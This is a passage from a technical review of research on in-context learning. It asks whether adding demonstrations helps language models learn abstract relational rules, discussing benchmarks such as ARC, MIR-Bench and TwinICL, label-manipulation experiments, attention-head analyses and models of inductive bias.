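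The solved problems helped most when they were complete. Removing the walks from them lowered accuracy a great deal, keeping the walks but replacing the answers with random fruits lowered it more, and removing the pairs lowered it the most. Solved problems on maps with a different layout still helped, so a model does not need to have seen the query's layout before.

The small models apparently represent the map without solved problems. Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell which fruits were neighbours. It did this about equally well with no solved problems and with 32. They conclude that the solved problems mainly help the model use a map it has already built. If so, the models resemble the adults in Kroupin and Carey's experiment, who had the concept "same" but did not always see that it was relevant.

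They tested this conclusion by erasing the map information from the model's activity and comparing the damage with that from erasing an equal amount of unrelated activity. The gap was larger with 16 solved problems than with none in all 15 combinations of model and map layout, and significantly so in 12. But their results table shows that the damage from erasing the map grew in only 8 of the 15, while the damage from erasing unrelated activity shrank in all of them. Most of the change in the gap came from the model becoming more robust to random interference, which is weaker evidence that it had begun to rely on the map.

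Even with these reservations, GPT-6.1-Terra's result contradicts the general claim that examples do not help with abstract relations. It is still compatible with the near-chance scores on neighbouring shapes in TwinICL, because GPT-6.1-Terra is newer and stronger than the models that got those scores, and each of its 32 examples was a complete solved problem with its own walk and several pairs.

The same study placed solved ARC puzzles before a new ARC puzzle, which kept its own example pairs. The solved puzzles followed different rules, so they could not reveal the new puzzle's rule. The Qwen3, Gemma and Ministral models tested this way solved too few new puzzles outright for a useful comparison, so the researchers measured the share of correct cells. That share rose with more solved puzzles in the prompt. However, copying the input grid unchanged gets 51% of the cells right on the first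 version of ARC and 57% on the second. A model could raise its share by learning to produce a grid of the right size and leave most cells unchanged, without finding any more rules.

### Hidden functions and formal languages

Suppose a rule squares a number and caps the result at 100. The examples 2 → 4, 3 → 9 and 6 → 36 also fit plain squaring, which would give 144 for 12 instead of the correct 100. Revealing the cap takes an example above 10, such as 15 → 100, no matter how many smaller ones are given.

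*MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tests hidden rules of this kind using 693 short functions from introductory programming exercises. GPT-4o wrote code to generate suitable inputs, and 15 models received between 4 and 2,048 input-output pairs for each function. For most models, accuracy stopped rising at or before 256 examples, although the prompt still fitted within their input limits.

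They also selected 300 functions on which they expected extra examples to help most. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of five of the models on those functions, with no restrictions on how the models answered.

| Model | 16 examples | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6 | 61.9 | 62.2 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.1 |
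| GPT-4o mini | 35.6 | 37.2 | 37.8 | 35.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 36.3 | 40.2 | 35.0 | 25.4 |

All five models, which date from 2024, improved by 2 to 5 points when the number of examples increased from 16 to 64. None improved further with 1,024 examples, and Mistral Large 2 lost 15 points.

The researchers selected the 300 functions using results from four of these five models and one other, in a way that favours rising curves. They first discarded every function for which none of the models used for selection gave a correct answer at any number of examples. They then chose from the rest partly by how much accuracy had improved on similar functions. MIR-Bench therefore cannot be used to measure how often accuracy stays at zero regardless of the number of examples, which would be the strongest case of examples failing to help.

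A control experiment shows that the models did use the information in new examples. Yan and colleagues took 16 examples and repeated them to lengthen the prompt. The advantage of new examples over repeated ones grew as the prompts got longer, then shrank beyond 512 examples, except in Mistral Large 2, which showed almost no advantage at any length. With 64 examples, accuracy fell only slightly as long as fewer than one in eight had a wrong output, so the models were evidently combining evidence from many examples.

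Harder functions gained more from a long prompt than easy ones. Of the properties Yan and colleagues used to predict the gain, the function's difficulty, as rated by a language model, mattered most. A model needs only a few examples to work out that a function adds two numbers, and further examples cannot improve on a correct answer. This could also explain DeepSeek-R1's small gain at Level 1 of DRE-Bench. A simple pattern task can therefore appear to gain more or less than a difficult abstract one, depending on which numbers of examples the experimenter compares.

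The form of the answer matters here too. When the six models tested had to write a program that computes the outputs, which the researchers then ran, their average gain between 16 and 64 examples was 1.7 points, compared with 3.7 when they answered in the normal way. But in Nishat and colleagues' study of grid puzzles, training models to write a program instead of the grid raised accuracy from 34% to 59% for Qwen1.5-MoE and from 44% to 52% for Qwen3-1.7B. So writing a program can raise a model's accuracy without making it learn more from each additional example.

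Formal languages offer a stricter way to compare rules. A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, such as all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s, or all those ending in 01. Mathematicians put both in the same class because a machine can check either rule by reading the string once and keeping track only of which of a few states it is in. If formal complexity determined how well models learn from examples, their accuracy should be similar on two tasks from the same class.

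In practice, however, a large study by de Wynter (2025), *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, found that accuracy varied between formally similar tasks, even after separating out the effects of memorised data, the choice of examples, and the style and phrasing of the prompt. As the number of examples grew, the choice of model and the prompt style stopped making much difference. TwinICL shows a similar contrast on a small scale. Models could almost always name the first of five shapes but stayed at chance when labelling a row's length as odd or even, although the same simple kind of machine can do both tasks.

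De Wynter argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, but that models do it by picking up regularities in the prompt, which leaves them sensitive to changes in the kind of input. The uneven results on similar tasks support the view that this way of learning is not robust. They also make it risky to generalise from a single puzzle, because an experimenter who tested only one formal language could conclude that examples work well or hardly work, depending on the language.

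### Recent scores and what they leave open

Many of the low scores above are out of date. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3% on the harder second version of ARC when Chollet, Knoop and colleagues introduced it in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025). By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb"). The failures of small models, models from 2024 and models that answer without reasoning therefore don't show the limits of what language models can do with abstract rules.

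However, we cannot tell from GPT-6.2 Astra's score how much it gains from additional examples, because each ARC puzzle comes with a fixed handful of pairs and the test never varies their number. Adding examples to the full set could raise the score by at most about 4 points, so an experimenter would learn more by removing pairs. They would have to remove one pair at a time and check each time whether the remaining pairs still determine the rule. Otherwise, accuracy would fall partly because the puzzle no longer had a single answer, as in the puzzle with the 5s.

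## What an example contributes: recognising the task, copying a near match, or learning a rule

Even when the demonstrations in a prompt determine a rule, a model can become more accurate without learning that rule. It may instead recognise a task it learned in training. A model trained on millions of film reviews can already distinguish praise from complaint, and a few labelled reviews in the prompt identify this as the task. One or two demonstrations are often enough, so accuracy should rise sharply at first and then level off.

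A model can also copy the answer from the demonstration most like the query. Each added demonstration may be a closer match, so accuracy should keep rising as long as closer matches turn up. The model can instead learn the rule, a mapping from inputs to outputs that it did not learn in training. Accuracy should then rise as the demonstrations eliminate competing rules, provided the model can represent the right one.

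We can calculate what each route would achieve on the question of whether the third and fourth of seven shapes match. Suppose that half the answers are "foo", that the other shapes are random draws from a vocabulary of twelve, and that three imaginary solvers see the same prompts. Their expected accuracies, in per cent, are roughly these:

| Examples | Recognises only the answer format | Copies the most similar example | Tests same-different rules |
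|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 78 |
| 8 | 50 | 51 | 98 |
| 16 | 50 | 54 | 100 |

The copier takes its answer from the demonstration that has the most shapes in the same places as the query. The rule tester considers the 21 rules of the form "foo if the shapes in these two places match", drops any that a demonstration contradicts and picks at random from the rest. A demonstration contradicts each wrong rule half the time, so about 20/2ᵏ wrong rules remain after k demonstrations. That leaves about 5 after two and fewer than 0.1 after eight.

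With 16 examples, most of the models that Xue and colleagues tested still scored near 50% on this kind of question. A solver that knew only the answer format would do as well, and one that copied the answer from a similar-looking example would do slightly better.

### Why a near match misleads

Suppose the prompt contains the first row below and the query is the second.

```
heart, circle, square, square, heart, oval, heart → foo
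heart, circle, square, oval,   heart, oval, heart →
```

The rows match in six of seven places, but the correct answer has changed from foo to bar. There are 77 ways to change one shape in the first row (seven places, eleven other shapes), and all 22 that alter the third or fourth shape reverse the answer. The answer to the frequency question is less sensitive to such changes. Hearts are the most common shape in the first row, and they remain so in 42 of the 45 single changes that leave one shape more common than all others.

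Still, 55 of the 77 changes keep the answer at foo, so copying the label from a row this similar would be right more often than not. The bigger problem is that such rows almost never turn up. A randomly drawn row has about one chance in 460,000 of matching the query in at least six places, and the best of 16 demonstrations typically matches it in two. Copying a partial match can also give the wrong answer. If the query has squares in both the third and fourth places, a demonstration with a square in only one of them must be labelled bar, which is wrong for the query.

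Copying answers from the demonstrations cannot explain the models' successes on these shape tasks either. If the twelve shapes are equally common as answers, 16 demonstrations of the frequency task will lack the right answer for a quarter of the queries. A model that only reused demonstrated answers could score at most 75%, but the six models scored 89% or more in text. They must have been taking the answer from the query.

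The two-shape rows give stronger evidence. For the query "heart, heart", every demonstration that contains a heart pairs it with a different shape, because no query appears among its own demonstrations. A model that copied the answer from the demonstration sharing the most shapes with the query would call the two hearts different. All six models correctly identified most of the matching pairs, so they were not relying on which shapes the rows shared.

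So whether copying works depends on what the model treats as similar. A model that compared rows by whether their third and fourth shapes match could copy from one foo example and one bar example without ever making a mistake, which would be equivalent to knowing the rule. The hard part is finding that way to compare rows.

### What random and reversed labels revealed

Early evidence suggested that demonstrations help almost entirely by letting the model recognise the task. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in 16-shot prompts with random ones from the same set, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". They tested six models, the largest of them GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each model answered both by choosing the most likely label for the input and by choosing the label that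 made the input most likely. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points.

Other changes to the demonstrations lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most comparisons. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model chose the label directly. Scores also barely improved beyond 8 examples, whether the labels were right or random. Min and colleagues suggested that a few examples are enough to show the format, the possible labels and the kind of text, while more examples mainly help a learner work out which inputs go with which labels. If so, a model that makes little use of the pairing would gain little from a longer prompt.

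The comparison between correct and random labels was less informative for some models. With the direct method, several models scored barely above chance on many of the classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave recognition and learning separate tests. They defined task recognition as a prediction that depends on which inputs and which labels appear in the prompt, but not on how they are paired:

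P(y | x, pairs) = P(y | x, inputs, labels).

The researchers tested task learning by removing all instructions and replacing the labels with random numbers that changed for every query, so no number had a fixed meaning. A model could work out what each number stood for only from the example pairs.

The results on 16 classification datasets matched the two predicted curves. With random labels, accuracy was above guessing but stayed mostly flat with more examples, and larger models did no better than small ones. The smallest GPT-3 model was about 10 points above guessing with 8 examples. With numbers as labels, more examples improved the accuracy of large models but not small ones. With 32 examples, the largest models did much better with correctly paired numbers than with randomly assigned words.

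The numbers worked less well on natural language inference, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Across the GPT-3 models, accuracy with 32 examples rose less with model size on this task than on sentiment. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to inference being harder. Inference is also more relational, since neither sentence determines the answer by itself, so comparing these two kinds of task cannot show which of these properties caused the difference.

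Reversed labels are a harsher test because the demonstrations contradict what the model already knows. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) labelled positive reviews as negative and vice versa, then scored the answers against the true labels. A model that followed the demonstrations should therefore score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, while small models hardly changed their answers.

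Wei and colleagues also used "foo" and "bar" as labels for ordinary language tasks, and larger models gained more from each increase in the number of examples. On RTE, an inference dataset, Google's PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights stayed around chance with 8 examples per label, and only the 540-billion version did clearly better. On sentiment, even small models beat chance without many examples. The researchers left two more datasets, one on matching questions to answers and one on pronouns, out of the main experiments after trying them, because even the largest models did very poorly in many settings. Their averages therefore over-represent tasks on which this kind of learning works.

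Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that random labels can make a model's predictions worse without lowering its accuracy. They recorded the probability that each model gave to the right label, at every number of examples from zero to the most that would fit. For Llama-2-70B on film-review sentiment, random labels reduced the average log probability of the right label by 0.51. This is equivalent to multiplying its probability by about 0.6, which can leave the most probable label unchanged. When a model given correct labels did better than guessing, replacing them with random labels nearly always made its predictions worse.

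Kossen and colleagues give several reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect from random labels. The earlier study measured only whether answers were right or wrong, included only one model with more than 20 billion weights, and used 16 examples per prompt. Random labels do more damage as the prompt gets longer. But on four datasets that involve comparing two sentences, Kossen and colleagues found that smaller models struggled to beat guessing even with correct labels, so their evidence that labels matter comes mostly from other tasks.

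Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have seen in training, which was to identify which of two co-authors had written each of their private messages to each other. Accuracy increased with the number of examples, and every model except one small Falcon model beat guessing. A model may know in general what it means to identify an author, but it had to learn these two people's styles from the prompt. The models also learned reversed sentiment labels to some extent, including models smaller than those that did so in the PaLM and GPT experiments. However, their confidence levelled off below its usual level, and nothing in the curves suggested that more examples would close the gap.

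These experiments rule out recognition as the whole explanation. But most of them show a model attaching a new label to a distinction it already had, such as that between praise and complaint. Pan and colleagues suggest that a model might map an arbitrary symbol back to a familiar concept, and that this may be "an advanced form of 'task recognition'". Sentiment datasets test only whether a model can learn what a label such as foo stands for. The neighbour task also requires it to find out which of 21 possible comparisons matters.

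### Looking up examples or combining them

The best evidence for copying comes from tasks with many labels. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of Llama-2 and other models with up to about 2,000 examples. It restricted their output to valid labels, so learning the answer format could not explain the gains. For a Llama-2 version adapted to long prompts, accuracy rose by an average of 36.8 points across five datasets when the number of examples increased from 10 to 1,000.

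In Banking-77, one of the datasets, the task is to sort customers' messages into 77 categories, such as a lost card or a failed top-up. When the prompt had a single example, choosing it by keyword overlap with the query instead of at random added 51.5 points. With 1,500 examples, choosing them the same way added only 4.9. This is what we would expect if the model copies from near matches, because one random example rarely belongs to the right category, while 1,500 will include something close to almost any query. Copying can also explain why 50 well-chosen sentence pairs worked as well as 250 random ones in the ten-language translation study.

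Bertsch and colleagues then tested whether the model needs to compare the examples with one another. Normally, when a model processes an example, it can draw on everything earlier in the prompt. They let each example draw only on nearby blocks of examples and the first block, while the query could still draw on all of them. With blocks of 50 examples, the model kept 95% of its normal performance on Banking-77. Adding more blocks of the same size raised accuracy a great deal. They conclude that the model benefits mainly from having more relevant examples to retrieve, rather than from learning a better boundary between the categories.

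The experiment does not quite exclude rule learning. With blocks of 50, the model could still use up to 199 other examples when processing each one, and performance fell to near zero when blocks had fewer than 10. The researchers also left the model's access unrestricted at the query, so it could combine evidence from all the examples there. The examples also do not act as independent entries in a lookup table. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 examples from a 151-category dataset by label, without changing any of them, accuracy dropped by 25.7 points.

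In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, for the capitals of countries. Accuracy was 0% with no examples and 70% with one, and further examples added little. The model had evidently already learned many capitals and needed the example only to recognise the task.

In the other task, the input was a string of 1 to 10 random letters, and the answer was 0 if the string had fewer than six letters and 1 otherwise. A model cannot infer that rule from one example such as "wkc → 0". Accuracy rose gradually and passed 80% only with more than seven examples.

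Copying could also produce this slower curve, which looks like rule learning. If the lengths are equally common, a solver that reused the answer of the example closest in length would be right about 95% of the time with eight examples, without learning a cutoff. LLaMA-7B did worse. The solver does well because it compares the strings by length, the only feature that determines the answer here. In the neighbour task, no single shape or count determines the answer.

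Zheng and colleagues also tried a task that is relational by the standard used here, in which the model received two numbers and had to answer 1 if the second was at least as large as the first. Its accuracy was 57% with 8 examples and 71% with 16, so more examples seem to have helped with a relation, even in a small, early model. But a shortcut could explain this rise. If the numbers were evenly distributed digits from 0 to 9, a model that ignored the first and answered 1 whenever the second was 5 or more would be right 75% of the time.

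### Signs of recognition and learning inside models

At each point in a prompt, a language model holds its working state as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Researchers can copy a vector from one prompt into another to see what it carries over, a method called patching. Earlier work found that a vector taken from the end of a prompt with demonstrations, called a "task vector", makes the model do the same task in a prompt without any. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that this vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations.

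Zheng and colleagues found that, on the capitals task, LLaMA-7B did about as well with a single patched vector, taken from a prompt with three or more examples, as it did with the real examples. On string length, the same method left the model near chance. Patching the vectors at the answer of every example worked better, which suggests that each example contributes its own part of the rule and that the model combines the parts at the query.

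The difference is smaller in their table than in their description. On simple strings, accuracy was 78% with real examples, 66% with the separate vectors and 61% with a single averaged vector. On a similar task, deciding whether a digit was 5 or more, the averaged vector did slightly better than the separate ones (62% against 60%). Their results fit the idea that a rule that takes several examples to learn is spread over those examples, but the results come from only one model.

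Later work located recognition and learning in different attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the prompt to another. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, scored every head in Llama 3 8B on how strongly its output pointed towards the set of possible labels and on how well it favoured the right label over the wrong ones. They then disabled the top 3% of heads on each measure, using 8-shot prompts from seven classification datasets.

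When the researchers disabled the heads that pointed towards the label set, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. When they disabled the heads that favoured the right label, most answers were still valid, but accuracy dropped by about 30%. The two functions are therefore separable inside the model as well as in its answers. Disabling the second group made almost no difference when the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no mapping to learn.

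Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it, and many researchers regard them as the core of in-context learning. Yang, Cho and Inoue also found that these heads overlap mainly with the heads that point towards the label set. On these tasks, this literal copying seems to help the model identify the possible answers more than choose the right one.

Yang, Cho and Inoue use "learning" more broadly than Pan and colleagues do. If a model calls a review positive because it already understood praise, Pan and colleagues count this as recognition, while Yang, Cho and Inoue credit it to the heads that favour the right label. Those heads attend most to the query, so their existence doesn't show that the model learned a new mapping from the examples. Every prompt had 8 examples, so the experiment also can't show which heads account for accuracy rising as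 examples are added.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of examples in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They found attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they call lexical task heads, whose output names the task when translated into words. One such head produces "cities" on a country-to-capital prompt, and another produces "opposite" on an antonym prompt. On average, 73% of the lexical task heads for a task were the same whether the prompt contained examples or a written instruction.

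With more examples, more of these heads became active and their output became stronger. In 14 of 17 tasks, accuracy was positively correlated with either the number of active heads or the strength of their output. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a task counted if either correlation was positive, and any two quantities that grow with the number of examples will be correlated.

Their interventions are more persuasive. When Yang, Li and colleagues took the heads' average output from successful prompts and amplified it in failing ones, the model got some of them right. The heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. Recognition may therefore be gradual, with each added example strengthening the signal for the intended task until it outweighs the signals for competing tasks. Accuracy could then rise over several examples even if the model learns no new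 rule. However, all 17 tasks have simple names, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the mechanism extends to more abstract tasks.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, compared named concepts with more abstract ones. They looked for attention heads in two Llama 3.1 models whose activity was similar whenever prompts shared a concept, even if the language or question format differed. They summed the output of the best three heads to form a "concept vector". For antonyms and categories, English prompts, French or Spanish prompts, and multiple-choice prompts produced similar vectors. The vectors became more consistent with more examples, and the largest change came between one example and two. Consistency and accuracy rose together up to about five examples and then levelled off, roughly as expected if examples help the models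 recognise the task.

No such vector appeared for "previous" and "next". On a scale where 1 would mean that a head's activity perfectly followed the concept, the best head scored 0.75 for the named concepts and 0.16 for these two. The 70-billion-weight model still scored 98% on items such as naming the day before Tuesday or the letter after "a". It scored 62% when it had to find the letter or word just before or after an asterisk in a jumbled row, where guessing would give 25% if there were four candidates, as in the printed examples. The model could evidently answer many of these items without a shared representation of "next", perhaps by relying on memorised lists.

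The same model did much worse when memorised lists couldn't help. Opiełka and colleagues gave it an alphabet and one worked example of a letter puzzle (if abc becomes abd, ghi should become ghj). Its accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% with two letters moved, and zero with ten or twenty moved. Each alphabet had only 20 prompts, so 35% is seven right answers, but the fall from seven to none is too large to be chance. With an invented alphabet of symbols, it scored 15%, where chance was 10%.

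Of these studies, this one comes closest to explaining why more examples often don't improve accuracy on abstract tasks. If a model has no general representation of a relation, examples cannot make it recognise that relation, and similarities between letters or shapes are a poor guide. But each letter puzzle came with only one example, so we don't know whether more would have helped. The method also finds only representations that show up as consistent directions in the model's activity, and the model might represent "next" in another way. Even when the models had the correct concept vector for an antonym, they sometimes gave the wrong word.

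### Findings that fit and findings that do not

Recognising the task explains well why accuracy sometimes jumps and then levels off, as it did when the small Llama model saw a single article in the news topics task. Copying explains the steady gains on tasks with many labels and the large benefit of choosing examples that resemble the query. Neither helps a model much with the neighbour question, where the labels are arbitrary and there are no close matches, so a model that fails to learn the rule should score near chance on that task.

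A missing representation of sameness does not explain that failure well, because Gemma 4 31B could merge neighbouring duplicates and all six models in TwinICL could label two-shape rows. Representing positions was not enough either, since Qwen3.5-27B could reverse a whole row but rarely learned that the answer was always the third or fourth shape. Copying also cannot explain all the gains, because the strongest models improved at graph tracking, where copying specific pairs could not help them.

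The account also does not predict whether a model will use a method available to it. In the study of data tables, for instance, o3-mini could have copied the answers of similar rows, but hundreds of extra rows hardly improved its accuracy.

All three routes also imply that more examples should help or make no difference, so the declines on MNLI, HellaSwag and XSum need another explanation. A longer prompt may make the useful examples harder for the model to find. The model may also infer an unintended rule from the examples, in which case learning from them makes it perform worse.

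## When the model picks up the wrong rule

A model can pick up the wrong rule because both that rule and the right one fit the examples, or because it sticks to a favoured rule that the examples contradict. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how many other rules fit the examples.

### Counting the rules that fit

The imaginary rule tester described earlier considered 21 rules, one for each pair of places in a row of seven shapes, and took "foo" to mean a match. A model also has to find out which label means a match, which doubles the number of candidate rules to 42, of which 41 are wrong. If foo and bar are equally common and the other shapes are random draws from the twelve, each wrong rule still agrees with a random example about half the time. For instance, the first two shapes match in one row out of twelve, whatever the right answer is, so "foo if the first two shapes match"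 gives the right answer with probability

½ × 1/12 + ½ × 11/12 = ½.

On average, 41/2ᵏ wrong rules still fit after k examples, which is about 0.16 with 8 examples and 0.0006 with 16. (One of the 41, the right pair with the labels swapped, fails on the first example, but this hardly changes the totals.) The rule tester would still find the right rule almost every time from 16 examples, so lack of information doesn't explain why most models in TwinICL scored near 50% on such questions.

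This count depends on how balanced the labels are. If all seven shapes were drawn at random, only one answer in twelve would be foo. "Foo if the first two shapes match" would then agree with 85% of the examples, and an average of 1.4 wrong rules would still fit after 16 examples. But the demonstrations in TwinICL are probably close to balanced. Xue and colleagues draw them from the same pool of rows as the queries, and they give 50% as the score for guessing on the queries.

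A learner that considers more rules needs more examples, but only one more each time the number of rules doubles. Suppose we add every rule that depends on the shape in a single place, such as "foo if the third shape has only straight sides". Twelve shapes can be divided into foo shapes and bar shapes in 4,096 ways, and each division can apply to any of seven places, which makes nearly 29,000 rules. The expected number of these rules that fit by accident is 0.44 with 16 examples and 0.03 with 20.

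The argument fails if the learner considers every possible rule. There are about 36 million rows of seven shapes, and a rule could assign foo or bar to each row independently. For any row outside the prompt, half of the rules that fit the examples give foo and half give bar, however many examples there are. A learner with no preference among these rules would therefore stay at 50% accuracy on new rows. To generalise, a learner has to favour some rules over others, so a model's preferences account for its successes as well as its mistakes.

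### How a preference delays the rise

In Bayesian statistics, the log-odds of a hypothesis after some evidence are its log-odds beforehand plus the weight of the evidence. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, apply this to language models, with each example in the prompt as a piece of evidence. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, build on that work and write the accuracy after an amount N of context as

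accuracy = p₀ + (q − p₀) × logistic(b + γN¹⁻ᵅ).

Here p₀ is the model's accuracy before it adopts the hypothesis, q is its accuracy afterwards, b is the starting log-odds, and γ is the strength of the evidence. The parameter α lies between 0 and 1 and makes each further example count for less.

We can illustrate the effect of b with invented numbers. Suppose accuracy can range from 50% to 100%, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5. If the model starts with no preference (b = 0), it reaches 94% accuracy with 4 examples. If it starts with odds of about 400 to 1 against the right rule (b = −6), its accuracy is 51% with 4 examples, 56% with 16, 75% with 36 and 99% with 100. An experimenter who stopped at 16 examples would see a nearly flat curve and might conclude that the model could not learn the rule.

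Bigelow and colleagues' model closely predicted how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took on personas, such as that of a narcissist, as the number of examples grew, with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data. Adding a vector to Llama's internal activity also shifted the rise, as expected if this changed the starting log-odds. But they chose behaviours that were unlikely at first and that they expected Llama to master within 128 examples. Their results show that a steep rise can follow a flat start, but not how often a flat curve would rise with more examples.

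Kowalyshyn and colleagues propose that b is lower for more complex hypotheses. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks on two hidden maps of 16 words and had it name a neighbour of the last word. One map was a ring with 16 connections, and the other was a grid with 24. On the grid, the fitted b was lower and the model needed more text before it answered reliably. With only two maps, the experiment can't separate the effect of complexity from the effects of other differences between the maps. For example, a walk returns to recent words more often on a ring, which would also help a model that only copied earlier steps.

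### When examples fit a simpler rule

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested which of two rules GPT-4 would apply when both fitted every example. The inputs were strings of five to seven binary digits. One rule copied the first digit, and the other took the majority of three other digits. On queries where the two rules gave different answers, GPT-4 copied the first digit.

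More examples of this kind cannot correct the model, because they all fit the simpler rule too. If the experimenter had intended the majority rule, GPT-4 would have scored below 50% on these queries. Accuracy could even fall as examples were added, since each one would be further evidence for the wrong rule.

Deora and colleagues also report that GPT-4 used the majority rule when only that rule fitted the examples. But as they describe those prompts, the majority answer was the opposite of the first digit in every example and in the query. A model that simply reversed the first digit would have scored just as well, so this part of the test does not show that GPT-4 learned the more complex rule.

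Their experiments with small models trained from scratch suggest that the preference for simple rules comes from the training data. Models trained on both simple and complex sequences used the simple explanation when it was sufficient, but models trained only on complex sequences did not, even when the prompt contained a simple sequence.

*Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) tested several language models on made-up number concepts such as "bnik", using labelled examples. The models did better on concepts with shorter logical definitions. But a definition's length depends on the terms available. A model that can use "same" as a single term can state the rule "the third and fourth shapes are the same" briefly. Without that term, the rule becomes a list of twelve cases, starting with "both are hearts or both are circles". A preference for short rules could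 therefore help one model with the neighbour task and hinder another.

Models sometimes choose a feature that is harder to detect over an easier one. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), GPT-3 models received examples whose labels fitted both the sentiment of a text and a superficial feature such as its punctuation. The models strongly favoured sentiment. Adding an instruction or using meaningful labels could change which feature they used, but strong preferences were hard to overcome.

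### Comparing two numbers

The clearest measurements of such preferences across many examples come from Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They gave Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 labelled "Baz" or "Rud". When each pair is plotted as a point, with the first number on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, a straight line separates the two labels. If the line is horizontal, the label depends only on the second number; if it is at 45°, on which number is larger; and if it is at 30°, on a weighted combination of the two.

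The researchers gave Llama-3-8B up to 200 examples of each label in the prompt and tested it on all 10,000 possible pairs, with 20 random seeds for each angle. The model did better when the line was horizontal, vertical or at 45° than at other angles, although the angles are in principle about equally difficult.

Two biases explain this pattern. With few examples, the model tended to extend a label to new pairs that had one of the same numbers in the same position. This helps when only one number determines the label. The model also tended to label pairs by which number was larger, which helps when the true line is at 45°. The line that best fitted the model's answers was steeper than the true line when the true line was at 30°, and shallower when it was at 60°. Both biases were still detectable with 200 examples of each label, after accuracy had levelled off.

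A wrong rule of this kind can produce an accuracy curve that looks like successful learning. If the line separating the labels passes through the middle of the plot at 30°, a model that classifies each pair only by which number is larger will be right on 89% of pairs. Its accuracy could rise quickly as it learned which label meant "larger", then stay flat at 89%. To get the remaining 11% right, the model would have to stop relying on that comparison. For a horizontal line, the same rule would be right 75% of the time.

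"Which number is larger?" compares two items, so at least one model tends to apply a relational rule even when the right answer depends on a single number. The difficulty with neighbouring shapes therefore cannot come from a general tendency to avoid relational rules.

Training the model's weights on the same examples, in the same order, gave similar accuracy but a weaker bias towards 45°, so the examples alone don't explain the bias. Qwen3-8B and two Gemma 3 models showed similar biases when they learned from prompts, especially with few examples, although several newer and larger models were less accurate than Llama-3-8B. Replacing the numbers with adjectives ranging from "abysmal" to "amazing" slowed Llama-3-8B's learning and weakened its biases. The model also learned more slowly when the rule combined two lines and could not be expressed by a single line, and the angle mattered less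 in that case.

### Labels in a fixed order

Confavreux and colleagues then changed the order of the labels. When Baz and Rud strictly alternated, Llama-3-8B gave every query the label that came next in the sequence and ignored the numbers, even for pairs that appeared in the prompt with the other label. This happened with all 10 sets of examples. The model had learned the order of the labels, although from its score of 50% it would seem to have learned nothing.

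The calculation with 42 rules leaves out this possibility because it considers only the contents of each row. If the labels strictly alternate, the rule "the answer is whatever comes next in the alternation" fits every example, so adding more examples cannot eliminate it and can make it seem more likely. Two examples with different labels are weak evidence of a pattern, but random labels would alternate perfectly over 16 examples only about one time in 33,000. A model could therefore start to learn the intended rule from a few examples, then drop back to 50% accuracy as the alternation became more obvious.

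Longer patterns had little or no detectable effect. One repeated the eight labels 12121221, where 1 and 2 stand for the two classes. This cycle would also have predicted every label after the first repetition, so Llama-3-8B seems to favour very short cycles rather than any regular order.

An experimenter can cause this problem by accident when alternating labels to keep them balanced. Shuffling the examples avoids it. Strict alternation is unlikely to explain the scores on neighbouring shapes, because Xue and colleagues sampled their demonstrations at random. Eight foo and eight bar examples in random order alternate perfectly in only about one prompt in 6,400.

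Order usually has a much smaller effect. *Order Matters* (2025) compared reordering the same examples with choosing different ones. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.020 across different orders and 0.023 across different selections. The two effects were almost equal on classification tasks, but the choice of examples mattered clearly more on open-ended tasks.

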